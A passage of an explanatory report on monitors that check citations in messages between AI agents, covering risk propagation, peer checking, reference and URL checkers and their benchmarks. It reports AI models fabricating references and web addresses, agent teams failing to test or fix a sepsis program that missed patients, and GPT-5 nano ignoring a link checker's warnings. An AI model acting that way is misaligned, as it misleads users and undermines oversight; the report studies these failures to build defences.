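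hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) × ∏ⱼ (1 − tⱼᵢ hⱼ)

where the product runs over the agents *j* that *i* reads. An agent avoids error only if it makes none itself and takes none from a colleague. Given one agent that later made an error and one that didn't, HalluProp ranked the first as riskier about 85% of the time, and it needed less than a second. Giving the riskiest agent a more cautious role description led to 67.6% correct answers on average, compared with 63.5% for GUARDIAN and 55.7% for plain debate.

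Some of the role descriptions in the test were deliberately vague or misleading, which probably made the risky agents easier to spot. HalluProp can help someone design a team, but it can't detect a particular false claim. Lin and colleagues present it as an addition to monitoring during the run.

### Can agents check each other?

A team could do without a separate monitor if its agents reliably checked each other's work. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, both arrangements that used agents as checkers did much worse on general knowledge than plain debate did. In the Challenger instructions, the researchers told agents that a malicious colleague was present and asked them to label each message safe or unsafe, which may have led the agents to reject correct answers. Checking helped in some other tests. When the researchers altered messages in transit instead of compromising an agent, the inspector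 raised GPT-4o's accuracy in mathematics from 51% to 60%.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied a different problem, in which all the agents cooperated but none took responsibility for the whole. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine, with a lead dividing the work among eight workers, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could meet both the task's target for catching cases and its limit on costs. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but at most 5 with two less capable models.

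A language model then read the agents' transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program and to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The workers mostly kept to their own tasks, and none of those tasks covered faults in the combined result.

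Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues required a dedicated reviewer, another worker or the lead to approve every piece of work, and also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the lead write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one worker responsible for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any file. This combination was also the most reliable on a second task, a news recommender, where the gaps were smaller.

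The experiment measured how teams handled a trade-off between safety and cost, not whether they caught false claims or fabricated references, but the same thing could easily happen with citations. A writing agent may leave Worker A to check its own reference, while Worker A assumes that someone will check the final report. Making one agent explicitly responsible for the references would probably help, provided it can open the sources. If it can read only the messages, it has no more evidence about the 412 patients than the writing agent had.

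## How can a program check that a cited source exists?

How an existence check works depends on whether the message cites a scholarly work or a web address.

### A scholarly reference, step by step

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Extract the title, authors, journal, year and identifier from the message.
2. Look up the identifier, usually a DOI, and retrieve the record that belongs to it.
3. Compare the title, authors and other fields of that record with the citation.
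4. If there is no identifier, or its record doesn't match, search several databases for the title.
5. Score how closely the best candidate matches the citation.
6. Return a verdict: found, mismatched, not found or undecided.

"Mismatched" means the work exists but some details in the citation are wrong. "Undecided" covers lookups that failed for technical reasons and matches that are too ambiguous to classify.

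In the drug-trial example, the lookup of Worker A's article could end in several ways:

| What the DOI leads to | What the title search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The cited article | Not needed | Found |
| An article about knee surgery | The cited article, under another DOI | Mismatched |
| An article about knee surgery | No similar title in any database | Not found |
| Nothing, because nobody registered it | The cited article, under another DOI | Mismatched |
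| No response from the server | One database finds nothing and the others don't respond | Undecided |

In the second and third rows, the DOI is real but belongs to another paper. If a title search finds the cited article, the monitor can correct the DOI; otherwise, the reference may be fabricated. A "not found" result doesn't prove fabrication, because every database has gaps.

Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free web tool that shows how the search and the scoring can work. It searches first in Crossref, a registry with records of over 140 million works that have DOIs. If Crossref returns nothing, or if the best candidate scores below 70 out of 100 or has a conflicting field, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of research papers. It compares titles with the formula

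similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two titles and lev(a, b) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. The tool first converts both titles to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits.

Suppose Worker A's article has the title "A randomised trial of drug X in hypertension". If a database spells it "randomized", the similarity is 97%. A different paper on "hypotension", or low blood pressure, would still reach 95%. The title is therefore not enough, and the tool also checks which of the recorded surnames appear in the citation. If the title matches well but the authors don't, it calculates

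confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

A citation with a perfect title scores 75 if half of the authors match and 50 if none do. The tool then subtracts more points for specific faults, such as 10 to 20 for each name that looks invented.

According to Abbonato's pseudocode, the tool's author check confirms only authors who appear in all three databases and flags the others as potentially fabricated. If one database lacks a genuine article, the tool would therefore wrongly flag all the article's authors.

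### Other ways to search and compare

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a simpler checker on AtomGPT, a website with AI tools for scientists. A language model extracts the title, authors, journal and year, and the program searches only Semantic Scholar. It gives each candidate the score

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

where each part runs from 0 to 100, and it keeps the highest score. From 80 upwards the reference counts as "verified", from 60 to 79 as "partial", and below 60 as "likely hallucinated".

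With these weights, a reference with a perfect title and journal but entirely wrong authors scores 75, just below the threshold for "verified". This matters because fabricated titles often resemble real ones. Neralla and colleagues tested the checker on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The checker labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. In the partial cases, title similarity averaged 94, and author similarity averaged 8 where the program had found any authors. The test included no genuine references, so it could not measure the false positive rate.

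The score also leaves out the identifier, so Worker A's reference would count as verified even with the DOI of the knee-surgery article. If the program can't extract any authors or journal, it uses the title score in their place, so a real paper's title alone gets 100. If Semantic Scholar limits requests and returns nothing, the score is zero and a genuine reference looks fabricated. A monitor should return "undecided" in that case and try again later.

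*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare each citation with a retrieved record. The program searches the preprint server arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in turn until it finds a sufficiently similar title, and searches the web if it finds none. The model then scores the citation against the record from 0 to 10, so the check doesn't depend on the model having memorized the paper.

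The program classifies a reference as an exact match if it scores at least 7.25, as nonexistent if it scores below 1.25, and as a real work with wrong details if it scores anything between. Khajavi and colleagues chose these thresholds on 190 physics references and tested them on 792 others, after GPT-4o-mini had altered about two thirds of the whole set. The thresholds probably won't suit every field or model. The instructions tell the model to give 2 or 3 points if the citation describes a different paper or is heavily corrupted, yet the program would report such a reference as a real work with wrong details.

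If an identifier leads to a real work with a very different title, CiteCheck uses a second model call to review the verdict and instructs the model that a matching identifier doesn't make a citation correct. The full system assigned the right label to 88.9% of the references. Accuracy fell to 84.9% without the review and to 82.9% without the web search.

The search alone took 8.7 seconds per reference on average. It took 6.3 seconds for correct references and 13 seconds for fabricated ones, because the program usually has to try more sources before it can conclude that nothing matches. Checking 20 references one after another would delay a message by almost three minutes.

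A low score can mean that the citation contradicts the record, or only that the record is incomplete. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes these cases by labelling each field as a match, a conflict or missing. Its program also adapts the search to the type of source, for example by looking for books in Google Books and starting with the cited address for web pages. Fixed rules settled 80% of the references in the main test, and a language model decided the rest by a majority of three verdicts. Because databases often store incomplete author lists, the program counts extra authors in a citation as a conflict only if two independent records lack those names.

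CiteAnchor also decides separately whether a citation is wrong and which work it refers to. One reference in the test gave the title of a real paper but listed ten authors, seven of whom were not among the paper's thirteen. The program marked the reference as wrong but still identified the paper from its title. Another reference named a survey on deploying language models that apparently doesn't exist, with an arXiv identifier that belonged to a different paper. Several web pages repeated the reference, and the three other methods in the comparison accepted it. CiteAnchor rejected it because no bibliographic record had that title. A page that repeats a reference shows only that someone else cited it, so if agents publish a report with a fabricated reference, a later check could mistake that report for evidence that the source exists.

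Untraceable references often have real identifiers. Human annotators could not establish a source for 39 references in the test set that had an arXiv identifier. In 35 of these the identifier was valid, but none of them led to a paper with the cited title.

CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna had 81% recall, 88% precision and a 1.9% false positive rate on 3,356 references from real papers. Much of this performance came from using separate steps. When the same model judged the same records in a single step, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 to 0.64.

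The separate steps also help with corrections. Among the faulty references whose source could be traced, the model with ordinary web search proposed a source for 85%, and CiteAnchor did so for 66%. But when no source could be established, the model with web search correctly flagged the reference and named no source in only 31% of cases, while CiteAnchor did so in 92%. Flagging a reference without naming a source is probably the more important ability for a monitor that sends corrections to a worker, because a wrong correction would replace one false reference with another that appears to have passed a check.

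All these lookups send references to outside services, which could reveal the subject of confidential work. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a package that can run entirely offline and takes seconds on an ordinary laptop. But an offline checker can't confirm a paper newer than its stored records.

### A web address

Worker B cited a web page, which may have no authors or journal to compare. The program requests the page, and the server returns a status code. Rao and colleagues released a short program called urlhealth that combines this code with their Wayback Machine test:

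| Server's response | Archived copy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (page delivered) | Not needed | Live |
| 404 (page not found) | Yes | Dead, so a stale link |
| 404 (page not found) | No | Likely hallucinated |
| Any other code, or no connection | Not checked | Unknown |

A "live" verdict is also weak evidence that the cited source exists. Some sites return code 200 along with a message that the page doesn't exist, and a working address may lead to an unrelated page. The monitor should therefore compare the page's title with the citation, as it does for a DOI.

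Code 403 means that the server refused the request. Many sites refuse requests from programs but show the same page to people. Rao and colleagues used an automated browser to reopen 600 of the addresses with "unknown" verdicts. Of the 383 that had returned 403, 16% showed the real page, 84% showed a paywall or another block, and only one was dead. About half of the addresses where the connection had failed were dead.

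Rao and colleagues count the blocked pages as "not dead", but a block shows only that the website works. A publisher that refuses all automated requests would also refuse a request for an invented address, so a refusal is not evidence for or against the page's existence.

Depending on the model that wrote the answers, between 7% and 17% of all addresses returned a 403 error, meaning the website refused the request. Most refusals came from academic publishers, so the problem particularly affects medical and scientific references. If a publisher's website refuses the request, the monitor can still look up the DOI or title in a database.

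### How many addresses were invented?

Rao and colleagues tested two collections of answers, all from models released in 2024 and 2025. The first came from DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They report that this collection contained 53,090 addresses, but the ten systems they analysed account for only 23,269 of them. The second contained 168,021 addresses that three models had cited in answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields.

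The table shows the results for the first collection. "Deep research" systems search and read in many steps before writing a long report, while the others are models that search once for each question.

| System | Addresses | Failed to load | Failed and had no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
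| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

By this test, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented. For the second collection, Rao and colleagues report only the share of addresses that failed to load, which was 8.2% overall and ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in medicine.

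Together, the two deep research systems invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-assisted models. Gemini's system, which cited 113 addresses per question, supplied almost three quarters of the deep research addresses, and OpenAI's system did better than the average search-assisted model. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over many steps of searching and writing, but the results are clearer evidence of a problem with Gemini's system than with deep research in general.

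Some of these addresses probably belonged to real pages that nobody archived. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, applied a similar test to conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that 613 people had donated. ChatGPT had cited 159,580 addresses that were known to have come from a search engine, and the test labelled 2% of them as hallucinated. A search engine normally returns pages that it has visited, so most of the pages labelled as hallucinated had probably existed but were never archived. More than half of the search results that now returned "not found" had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues' lowest figures, around 3%, may therefore consist largely of real pages that were never archived.

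Newer models seem to cite fewer bad addresses. When Amani and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts through models from 2026, 0.1% of the retrieved addresses were labelled as hallucinated for Grok 4.3, 0.2% for GPT-5.3 and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts were ordinary chat questions, which need fewer sources than a research report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research agents in *Cited but Not Verified* and found that 94% of the addresses from Gemini 3.1 Pro worked, as did 97% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 100% from GPT-5.4. They counted refused requests as failures, so the share of invented addresses was probably lower than the failure rates suggest.

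### Agents that check their own links

Rao and colleagues also gave three models urlhealth as a tool. Each model answered 435 questions and had several rounds in which it could check its addresses and replace the bad ones. The share of addresses that failed the check fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures count only confirmed failures. The tool returned "unknown" for 10% of Gemini's addresses and about 20% of the other two models'. If about a tenth of the unknown addresses were dead, as in the browser test, another 2% of GPT-5.1's and Claude's addresses would be dead. In the detailed results, 2.4% of the addresses that GPT-5.1 proposed are listed as dead or likely hallucinated, though it may have later dropped some of them. The experiment didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the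 answers.

A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but didn't act on the results. It kept proposing the same flagged addresses, and 48 invented ones remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the addresses still failed. A monitor outside the agent could block these addresses even if the agent didn't respond to the warning.

### Asking a model about its own reference

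Some checks use no database. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether repeatedly questioning a language model could expose a fabricated reference. They had each model generate 1,000 titles of computer science books and papers, then labeled each title as real or fabricated by searching the web for the exact title. GPT-4 fabricated 47% of its titles.

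The researchers then questioned the model in two ways. They asked it directly ten times whether the work existed and calculated the share of "yes" answers. They also asked an indirect question, who wrote the work, in three separate sessions and had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. They expected the model to name the same authors each time for a real paper but make up different names each time for a fabricated one.

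With GPT-4, both methods gave a real title a higher score than a fabricated one in almost 90% of pairs. The indirect question failed when a fabricated title suggested a likely author. GPT-4 had fabricated the book title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named the people who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also flag a real paper if the model can't name its authors. This would be common with work published after the model's training, such as a new drug trial.

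Agrawal and colleagues called their own methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and noted that a publication index would detect fabricated references more accurately. Newer models still benefit from a lookup. In Tong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 26% of the faulty references from memory and 81% when it used retrieved records in CiteAnchor.

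## How often are citation checkers right?

The measured accuracy of citation checkers varies widely. Within a single benchmark, recall ranged from 22% to 99% and the false positive rate from 4% to 70%. Some of this variation comes from the checkers themselves, but results also depend on which references the researchers tested, how well the databases covered them, and what counted as fabricated.

### The HALLMARK benchmark

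Kim and colleagues released HALLMARK in July 2026 and have since revised it. It contains 1,036 genuine references and 1,490 faulty ones. Nearly all the genuine references are to papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and the researchers kept only those with titles that appeared in at least two databases. The faulty references came from four sources:

- A program altered genuine references, for example by replacing the authors with those of another paper.
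- A language model wrote fictional references.
- The researchers designed some references to evade particular checks.
- They collected 108 real cases from audits of published papers.

The faults fall into 14 types, which Kim and colleagues grouped by how much work a person needs to find them.

| Work needed | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| One check | Invented DOI; non-existent journal or conference; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; year in the future |
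| Comparing several fields | Real authors with an invented title; wrong journal or conference; another paper's authors; preprint cited as published; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; authors missing from the list |
| Close reading or several searches | Title wrong by a word or two; wholly invented but realistic reference; preprint with the wrong conference and year |

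Language models detect some types of fabricated reference less reliably than others. GPT-5.1 caught every reference to a non-existent conference, but only 45% of references that listed another paper's authors and 58% of those with a slightly altered title. It caught 85% of references that a program had altered in simple ways, but 66% of those written by a language model. Simple alterations make up most of the benchmark, so the benchmark's recall figures are probably higher than they would be for references that agents invent.

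The table shows results for 1,119 of the references. "From memory" means the model saw only the reference and couldn't search. The program bibtex-updater is Kim and colleagues' own checker, which uses fixed rules and database searches.

| Checker | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% |
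| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater as a tool | 99% | 43% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82% | 5% |
| bibtex-updater first, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

More recent models may do better, but a model's score can change even when its name doesn't. Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and again in September, with the same instructions and references. Its recall rose from 75% to 91%, and its false positive rate rose from 7% to 15%. Anyone who runs a monitor on a hosted model should therefore retest it regularly. Shorter instructions also changed GPT-5.1's results. On a sample of 150 references, they cut its false positive rate from 58% to 21%, but its recall fell from 91% to 72%.

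### Why language models flag genuine references

Kim and colleagues identify three recurring problems, one of which appears when a model can search. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose from 13% to 43% when it could use bibtex-updater as a tool (both figures are from May). GPT-5.1's rate was already high and rose less. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, although every database lacks some real papers.

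To isolate this effect, the researchers removed the language model and applied three simple rules to the same searches of Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 84% | 73% |
| Flag if at least two lack it | 42% | 20% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25% | 5% |

The strictest rule cut false alarms by a factor of 15 but missed three quarters of the faulty references, because many of them have a real paper's title. To catch those, a checker also has to compare the other fields and flag contradictions, as bibtex-updater does.

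Fabricated references are also rare in practice, which lowers the share of flags that are correct. More than half of the references in the table's test were faulty, but Kim and colleagues consider 2% more realistic for papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, 200 of every 10,000 references would be fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch 183 of them and wrongly flag about 1,580 genuine ones, so only one flag in ten would be correct. For GPT-5.1, one in 25 would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro would do best among the models, with one in six, but it would miss more than half of the fabricated references. The rate may be even lower in published work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites estimates for 2025 of 0.2% to 1.9% across four large collections of papers.

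Models also tend to flag papers that are newer than their training data. On genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 15% to 76%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 stayed at about 12% and 7%. Opus accepted 84% of the new papers whose authors it couldn't name, so it wasn't simply recognizing them.

But each of the eleven models tested wrongly flagged between 95% and 100% of genuine biomedical references from 2026, usually because it treated the date as being in the future. Eight of them flagged at most 18% of biomedical references from 2021 to 2023. If Worker A's article on the blood-pressure drug had appeared this year, a model checking from memory might reject it for its date alone. Including today's date in the instructions would probably prevent the most obvious of these errors.

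In a different instruction, Kim and colleagues reminded models that their training data has a cutoff and told them to answer "uncertain" when in doubt. GPT-5.1 then stopped flagging genuine new papers, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the new references and 53% of the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the new references and 9% of the older ones.

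### A rule-based check followed by a language model

The best result in the table comes from a two-stage design. bibtex-updater searches for each reference and classifies it as genuine, faulty or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones go to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can make up to five searches for each. Any that remain uncertain count as faulty. This design had a recall of 0.990 and a false positive rate of 0.037. On a second set of 831 references, recall was the same and the false positive rate was 0.058.

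The first stage settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Claude, which judged 151 faulty and 2 genuine and left 84 undecided. Flagging all 237 without using a language model would therefore have given almost the same result, with a false positive rate of at most 4.1%.

This worked because nearly every uncertain reference in the benchmark was faulty. By design, databases could confirm every genuine reference, which favours any checker that relies on database searches. Kim and colleagues also developed bibtex-updater alongside the list of error types, so the benchmark partly mirrors the program's steps. For these reasons, they describe the results of bibtex-updater and the two-stage design as an upper bound and leave them out of their ranking.

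In a test on 152 genuine biomedical references from 2021 to 2023, bibtex-updater was undecided on 71%, compared with 14% of all references in the main test. The second stage, which uses Claude, was much more useful here. With it, the system reached a verdict on all 152, with a recall of 97.5% and a false positive rate of 18.9%, five times the rate in the main test. This higher rate matters because a monitor for medical research would have to check similar references.

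### Checkers on references from real documents

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 good and 33 bad, counting real works with wrong details as bad. The rates below are calculated from the counts they report.

| Tool | Bad references caught | Recall | Good references flagged | False positive rate |
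|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 97% | 36 of 71 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 94% | 34 of 71 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 88% | 28 of 71 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 73% | 53 of 71 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 55% | 20 of 71 | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so in this test its flags were no better than chance. It is designed for papers in the format of the ACL, a group of language technology conferences, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document, so the exact ranking of the tools could easily change. Even so, the false positive rates are far above the 4% or 5% that developers report for their own systems.

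Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, present both a checker and a larger benchmark. One part of the benchmark has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 with faults that the researchers introduced. The other has references from real papers, 2,889 of them correct and 467 faulty. CiteAudit accepts a reference only if

c(title) × c(authors) × c(identifier) × c(venue) × c(year) = 1

where each *c* is 1 if that field agrees with the retrieved record and 0 if it doesn't. A single wrong field therefore makes the whole reference "fake", although the rules allow for different spellings of names and for differences between a preprint and its published version.

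| Checker | Introduced faults: recall | Introduced faults: false positives | Real papers: recall | Real papers: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the introduced faults resemble natural ones because GPTZero caught 72% of each. That comparison leaves out the genuine references. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 in the first part but almost half of those in the second. A low false positive rate on a constructed benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a checker will rarely flag genuine references in real reference lists.

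CiteAudit has a large lead over the other checkers, but its developers labelled the benchmark with the same strict rule that the program applies. Under that rule, a checker loses recall if it accepts a citation that names the wrong conference for a real paper. The other models may also not have searched. Shi and colleagues looked at how some of them worked and found that the models didn't reliably search even when instructed to.

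CiteAudit treats a reference as a repeat and skips it if its embedding has a similarity above 0.92 to a verified one. In a team of agents, if one cites a real paper and another cites it with one word of the title changed, the altered citation might pass without a search.

Wholly invented works are the easiest for a database search to catch. Kim and colleagues also tested bibtex-updater on 341 references that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 on 42 subjects. Two other researchers, Walters and Wilder, had checked these references by hand. Bibtex-updater caught all 139 references to invented articles, but only 3 of the 12 that gave a real article the wrong authors. Its false positive rate was 7.6%. When GPT-5.1 used bibtex-updater as a tool, the model's false positive rate was 4.5%, compared with 47% on the machine learning papers. The genuine references in the ChatGPT set were journal articles that databases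 covered well, so the model rarely had to interpret an ambiguous result.

### Citations to court cases

Legal citations show what happens when the records exist but a checker can't open them. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, describes LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. Most of the excerpts come from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers widely used AI, and researchers inserted the errors. The benchmark's own paper, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), reports that 1,107 of the 4,499 citations in the benchmark are faulty, a much higher share than in real filings.

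The best system was GPT-5 working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web. It caught 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than GPT-5 did without searching. The share it caught varied greatly by type of error.

| Error | Recall |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a case with another name | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the legal point | 84.0% |
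| The quotation isn't exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The agent also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief cited a case as "216 F.3d 659" when it begins on page 659 of volume 276. These figures don't show how many correct citations the agent questioned.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute the low recall for page numbers to a lack of access. US lawyers cite cases by volume and page in published series called reporters, and free databases often omit the official page numbers. Many opinions are available only through the commercial services Westlaw and Lexis, if at all. Canada has a free database that covers all its jurisdictions, but its operator doesn't allow access by agents. A more capable model can't solve either problem. A monitor that can't access a page should return "undecided" for the page number, since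 finding no error means little if the page wasn't checked.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, when the researchers replaced a citation with a non-existent case or gave it the wrong name, they changed every copy in the brief so that a checker couldn't find the false version by comparing it with a correct one. Agents that copy a fabricated reference from each other also produce matching copies, so agreement between their messages isn't evidence that the source exists.

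### Faulty extraction and unreliable records

Many false alarms arise before the checker searches for a reference. Badalova and Mayr found that tools extracted references from PDFs inaccurately and were sensitive to formatting. When Kim and colleagues converted the ChatGPT references, a fault in their program dropped the last author from lists such as "A, B, & C", and bibtex-updater then flagged genuine references for incomplete author lists. Standard abbreviations of journal names, such as "ACM Trans. Graph.", also caused many false alarms because they differed too much from the full names.

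Some genuine works have no database record, or don't have one yet. More than half of the genuine references in HALLMARK have no DOI, because several major machine learning conferences don't register them. Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex can take weeks or months to add a new preprint. For a recent source, a monitor should search the preprint server itself and repeat the other searches later.

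A search can also fail even when the database has the record. In one set-up, 54% of the references had at least one search that never finished. Proper access keys and slower requests cut this to 10%, and the run took less than half as long because the program no longer wasted time on retries. In a smaller test, bibtex-updater withdrew 24% of its flags when arXiv was responding normally but only 12% when it wasn't. Published accuracy figures rarely come with the number of failed searches.

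An audit of the HALLMARK benchmark found 52 real papers that Kim and colleagues had initially labelled as hallucinated. Three language models then judged these papers and 80 faulty references from published work by majority vote. The majority was right about 97.5% of the faulty references but only 33% of the real papers. Adding more language models to a monitor therefore may not help much, since they can share a tendency to flag unfamiliar work as fabricated.

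A checker that looks only for a matching title can also make the opposite error and accept an invented reference because an index lists it. Google Scholar, for example, lists some works found only in other papers' references, so an invented article could appear there once a published paper cites it. Many invented references could be listed this way, since Badalova and Mayr cite an audit that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. None of these benchmarks measures how often invented references enter an index. A record from the publisher or the DOI registry is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on someone else having cited the work.

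### The dispute over what counts as fabricated

Researchers and conferences disagree about whether a reference is fabricated if it names a real paper but gives the wrong conference. They disagree even more about a reference that combines a real title with another paper's authors.

| Who is counting | Real title, wrong authors | Real paper, wrong conference |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, a machine learning conference, in its 2026 instructions | Not fabricated | Not fabricated |
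| Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References* | Fabricated, if the difference is substantial | Not fabricated |
| Shi and colleagues | Fabricated | Fabricated |
| Kim and colleagues | Fabricated | Fabricated, but with a separate label |

ICML counts a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a remotely similar title can be found. ICLR, another machine learning conference, also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". The ACL made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) adds a middle category, "partially valid".

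The choice of definition can change which checker ranks first. Four of HALLMARK's 14 types of faulty reference describe a real work inaccurately: a wrong conference, a preprint cited as published, an incomplete author list, and a preprint with the wrong conference and year. These four types make up 27% of the faulty references in the second test set. Kim and colleagues scored 20 systems on that set under three definitions, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. This coefficient combines correct and incorrect verdicts on both faulty and valid references into one number, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

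| Treatment of the four types | Two-stage system | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| A checker should flag them | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Left out of the test | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| A checker should accept them | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The two-stage system flagged 99% of the references of these four types, while bibtex-updater flagged 60%. This helps the two-stage system when such flags count as correct, but it loses first place when they count as false accusations. Under that last definition, 16 of the 20 systems changed rank.

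A conference that might reject a paper needs a narrow definition of a fabricated citation, because a flag accuses the author of something serious. A monitor for messages between agents can instead report "no such article found" separately from "article found, but the conference differs", and correct the second fault without delaying the message.

### From reference lists to agent messages

None of these tests used traffic between agents, so their exact rates don't apply to it. Most used references with separate fields for the title, authors, conference and year, whereas an agent may just write "the 2026 trial by Smith and colleagues". HALLMARK gives some idea of the effect of missing details. When Kim and colleagues removed the titles from 150 references, Gemini 2.5 Flash's false positive rate rose from 15% to 50%. Removing the authors instead raised it to 33%. Removing the DOI left it at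 15% but lowered the model's recall from 62% to 47%. Without a DOI, a program that looks up records would also lose its most direct way to search.

Agent messages have an advantage here because the system's designer can tell workers how to cite. If every worker has to give a title, authors and identifier in separate fields, the monitor avoids most of the extraction errors that affect PDFs. The monitor can also request missing details from the worker, which a conference can't easily do with thousands of submissions.

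Fabricated references may also be more common in raw agent messages than in published papers, because no person has checked the messages. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave GPT-5.1 about 100 legal drafting tasks, 6.6% of its citations were hallucinated. At that rate, about 29% of the citations flagged by a checker with Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on HALLMARK would actually be fabricated, compared with 10% if only 2% of all citations were fabricated. Agents that search before they cite may fabricate fewer citations, but they are also likely to find recent sources, which are the hardest for models and databases to confirm.

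Much of what agents cite isn't in any bibliographic database. Kim and colleagues excluded about a third of the original collection of ChatGPT references because they were books, book chapters or websites, which the database checkers couldn't look up. For a web page, the monitor has to request the address and use a web archive to tell stale links from invented ones. For a file or the output of a tool, it has to check the team's own storage and logs. These records can be more complete than a bibliographic database because the team's software can log every file and tool call. If Worker A cites a file in the shared folder and the logs show it never existed, the monitor can flag the reference with much more confidence than it could flag an obscure journal article missing from a database.

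## Did the agent read the source, and does it say what the message claims?

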